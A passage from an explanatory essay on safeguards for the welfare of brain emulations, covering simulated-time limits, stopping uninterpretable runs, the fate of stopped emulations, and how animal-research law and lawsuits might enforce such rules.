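A time limit is the easiest of these safeguards to enforce, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise distress. It should count simulated time, added up across all copies. If the limit were ten simulated minutes per run, a team could still create about a week of experience by running 1,000 copies. A strict limit would rule out research on slow processes such as learning and recovery from injury.

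A limit on simulated time would still allow some suffering. Patients in the audit were sometimes terrified within seconds, so even one simulated minute could be very bad. But the limit would prevent an emulation from spending months in distress because somebody forgot to switch it off.

Stopping an emulation whenever nobody can interpret its activity would keep it from spending longer in an unknown state. This resembles UCLA's instruction to treat an unexplained rise in heart rate as pain. The rule could stop runs often, because most activity in an early emulation may be hard to interpret. Even a good detector would interrupt long runs. If it checked once per simulated second and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it would give about three false alarms in eight simulated hours.

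The rule's main weakness is that a team eager to continue can persuade itself that it understands what it sees. The team should therefore write down before the run which patterns will count as interpretable. Someone outside the team could decide whether to stop. The European directive already requires institutions to name people responsible for ensuring that unnecessary suffering during a procedure stops. But an outside observer would also miss distress that looked like a familiar, harmless pattern, as the Cairns volunteers' wakefulness sometimes looked like anaesthesia.

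What should happen after a stop depends on whether the brain is an animal's or a human's. The directive requires researchers to kill an animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain. In a passage quoted by MercatorNet, Sandberg argues that the limits on ending a biological human's life should apply equally to a human emulation. He warns that this could leave society with many emulated "patients". Storing them would prevent further distress, but someone would have to maintain the storage and eventually decide whether to restart them.

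### Who would enforce the rules

Animal-research laws protect live animals, and extending them to emulations might achieve little. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice most often used in research, and that critics consider it poorly enforced. He also finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect the people and animals they are responsible for.

Existing law could encourage painful experiments on emulations. The European directive forbids a procedure on a live animal if EU law recognises another way to get the result. If an emulated mouse became accurate enough to count as an alternative, researchers would have to use it. But greater accuracy would make it more likely that the emulation could suffer as a mouse does.

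Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse, though he admits they would also profit from it. If an emulation had no outputs, they would need access to its internal records and a way to interpret them, and the company they wanted to sue would probably control both.

Bradley and Saad think now is a good time to consider how to treat emulations, because useful ones are not imminent and nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. Such an incentive may already be emerging, since Eon Systems has investors to satisfy and a public target for emulating a mouse.
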